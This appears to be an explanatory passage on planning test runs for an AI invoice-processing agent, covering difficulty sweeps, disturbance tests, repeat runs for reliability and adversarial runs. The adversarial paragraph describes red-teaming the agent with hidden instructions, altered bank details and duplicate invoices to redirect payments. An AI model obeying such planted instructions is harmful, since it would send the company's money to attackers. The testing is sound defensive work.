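The tester runs the sweep first, because its results are used to choose the difficulty of the other tests, and gives it the most runs, because it needs several levels. The difficulty parameter could be the number of purchase orders that one invoice covers, set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Testing 60 different invoices at each level takes 300 runs and gives a margin of error of at most 13 percentage points per level. The tester then takes 50 invoices from the level where success drops most and runs them again, once with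 double the budget and once in another scaffold. Those 100 runs help show whether the drop comes from the agent or from the test conditions.

To test the effect of disturbances, the tester picks a difficulty level at which the agent succeeds about 90 percent of the time, so that its score has room to fall. The agent processes the same 50 invoices under six conditions: no disturbance, a timeout, an outdated exchange rate, a wrong amount from the scanner, a renamed field, and reworded instructions. Each faulty run contains one fault, and another record always shows the correct value. Fifty invoices are enough to detect a drop from 90 to 70 percent, but not a drop of five points.

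The 200 repeats consist of ten runs on each of 20 ordinary invoices. An agent with a 99 percent chance of success on each run of an invoice has a 90 percent chance of passing all ten, but that falls to 35 percent if its chance on each run is 90 percent. The company will pay each real invoice only once, but the repeats help to show whether failures are concentrated in recognisable kinds of invoice. If they are, staff can handle those invoices themselves, but if failures are scattered at random, someone has to check every payment.

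In the last 100 runs, a person or a model tries to get the agent to send money to the wrong account, for example with hidden instructions, changed bank details or a second copy of a paid invoice. The attacker should follow up on attempts that nearly work instead of spreading attempts evenly. These runs produce a list of weaknesses to fix, and the company should not include their results in the agent's success rate.

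The split should depend on who approves payments and who can send the agent invoices. If a person will approve every payment, the company can use some of the repeat runs to test for the quiet faults that a reviewer might also miss. If anyone can email the agent an invoice, 100 runs are too few for the adversarial search, and a limit on what the agent can pay without approval will probably protect the company better than another few hundred runs.
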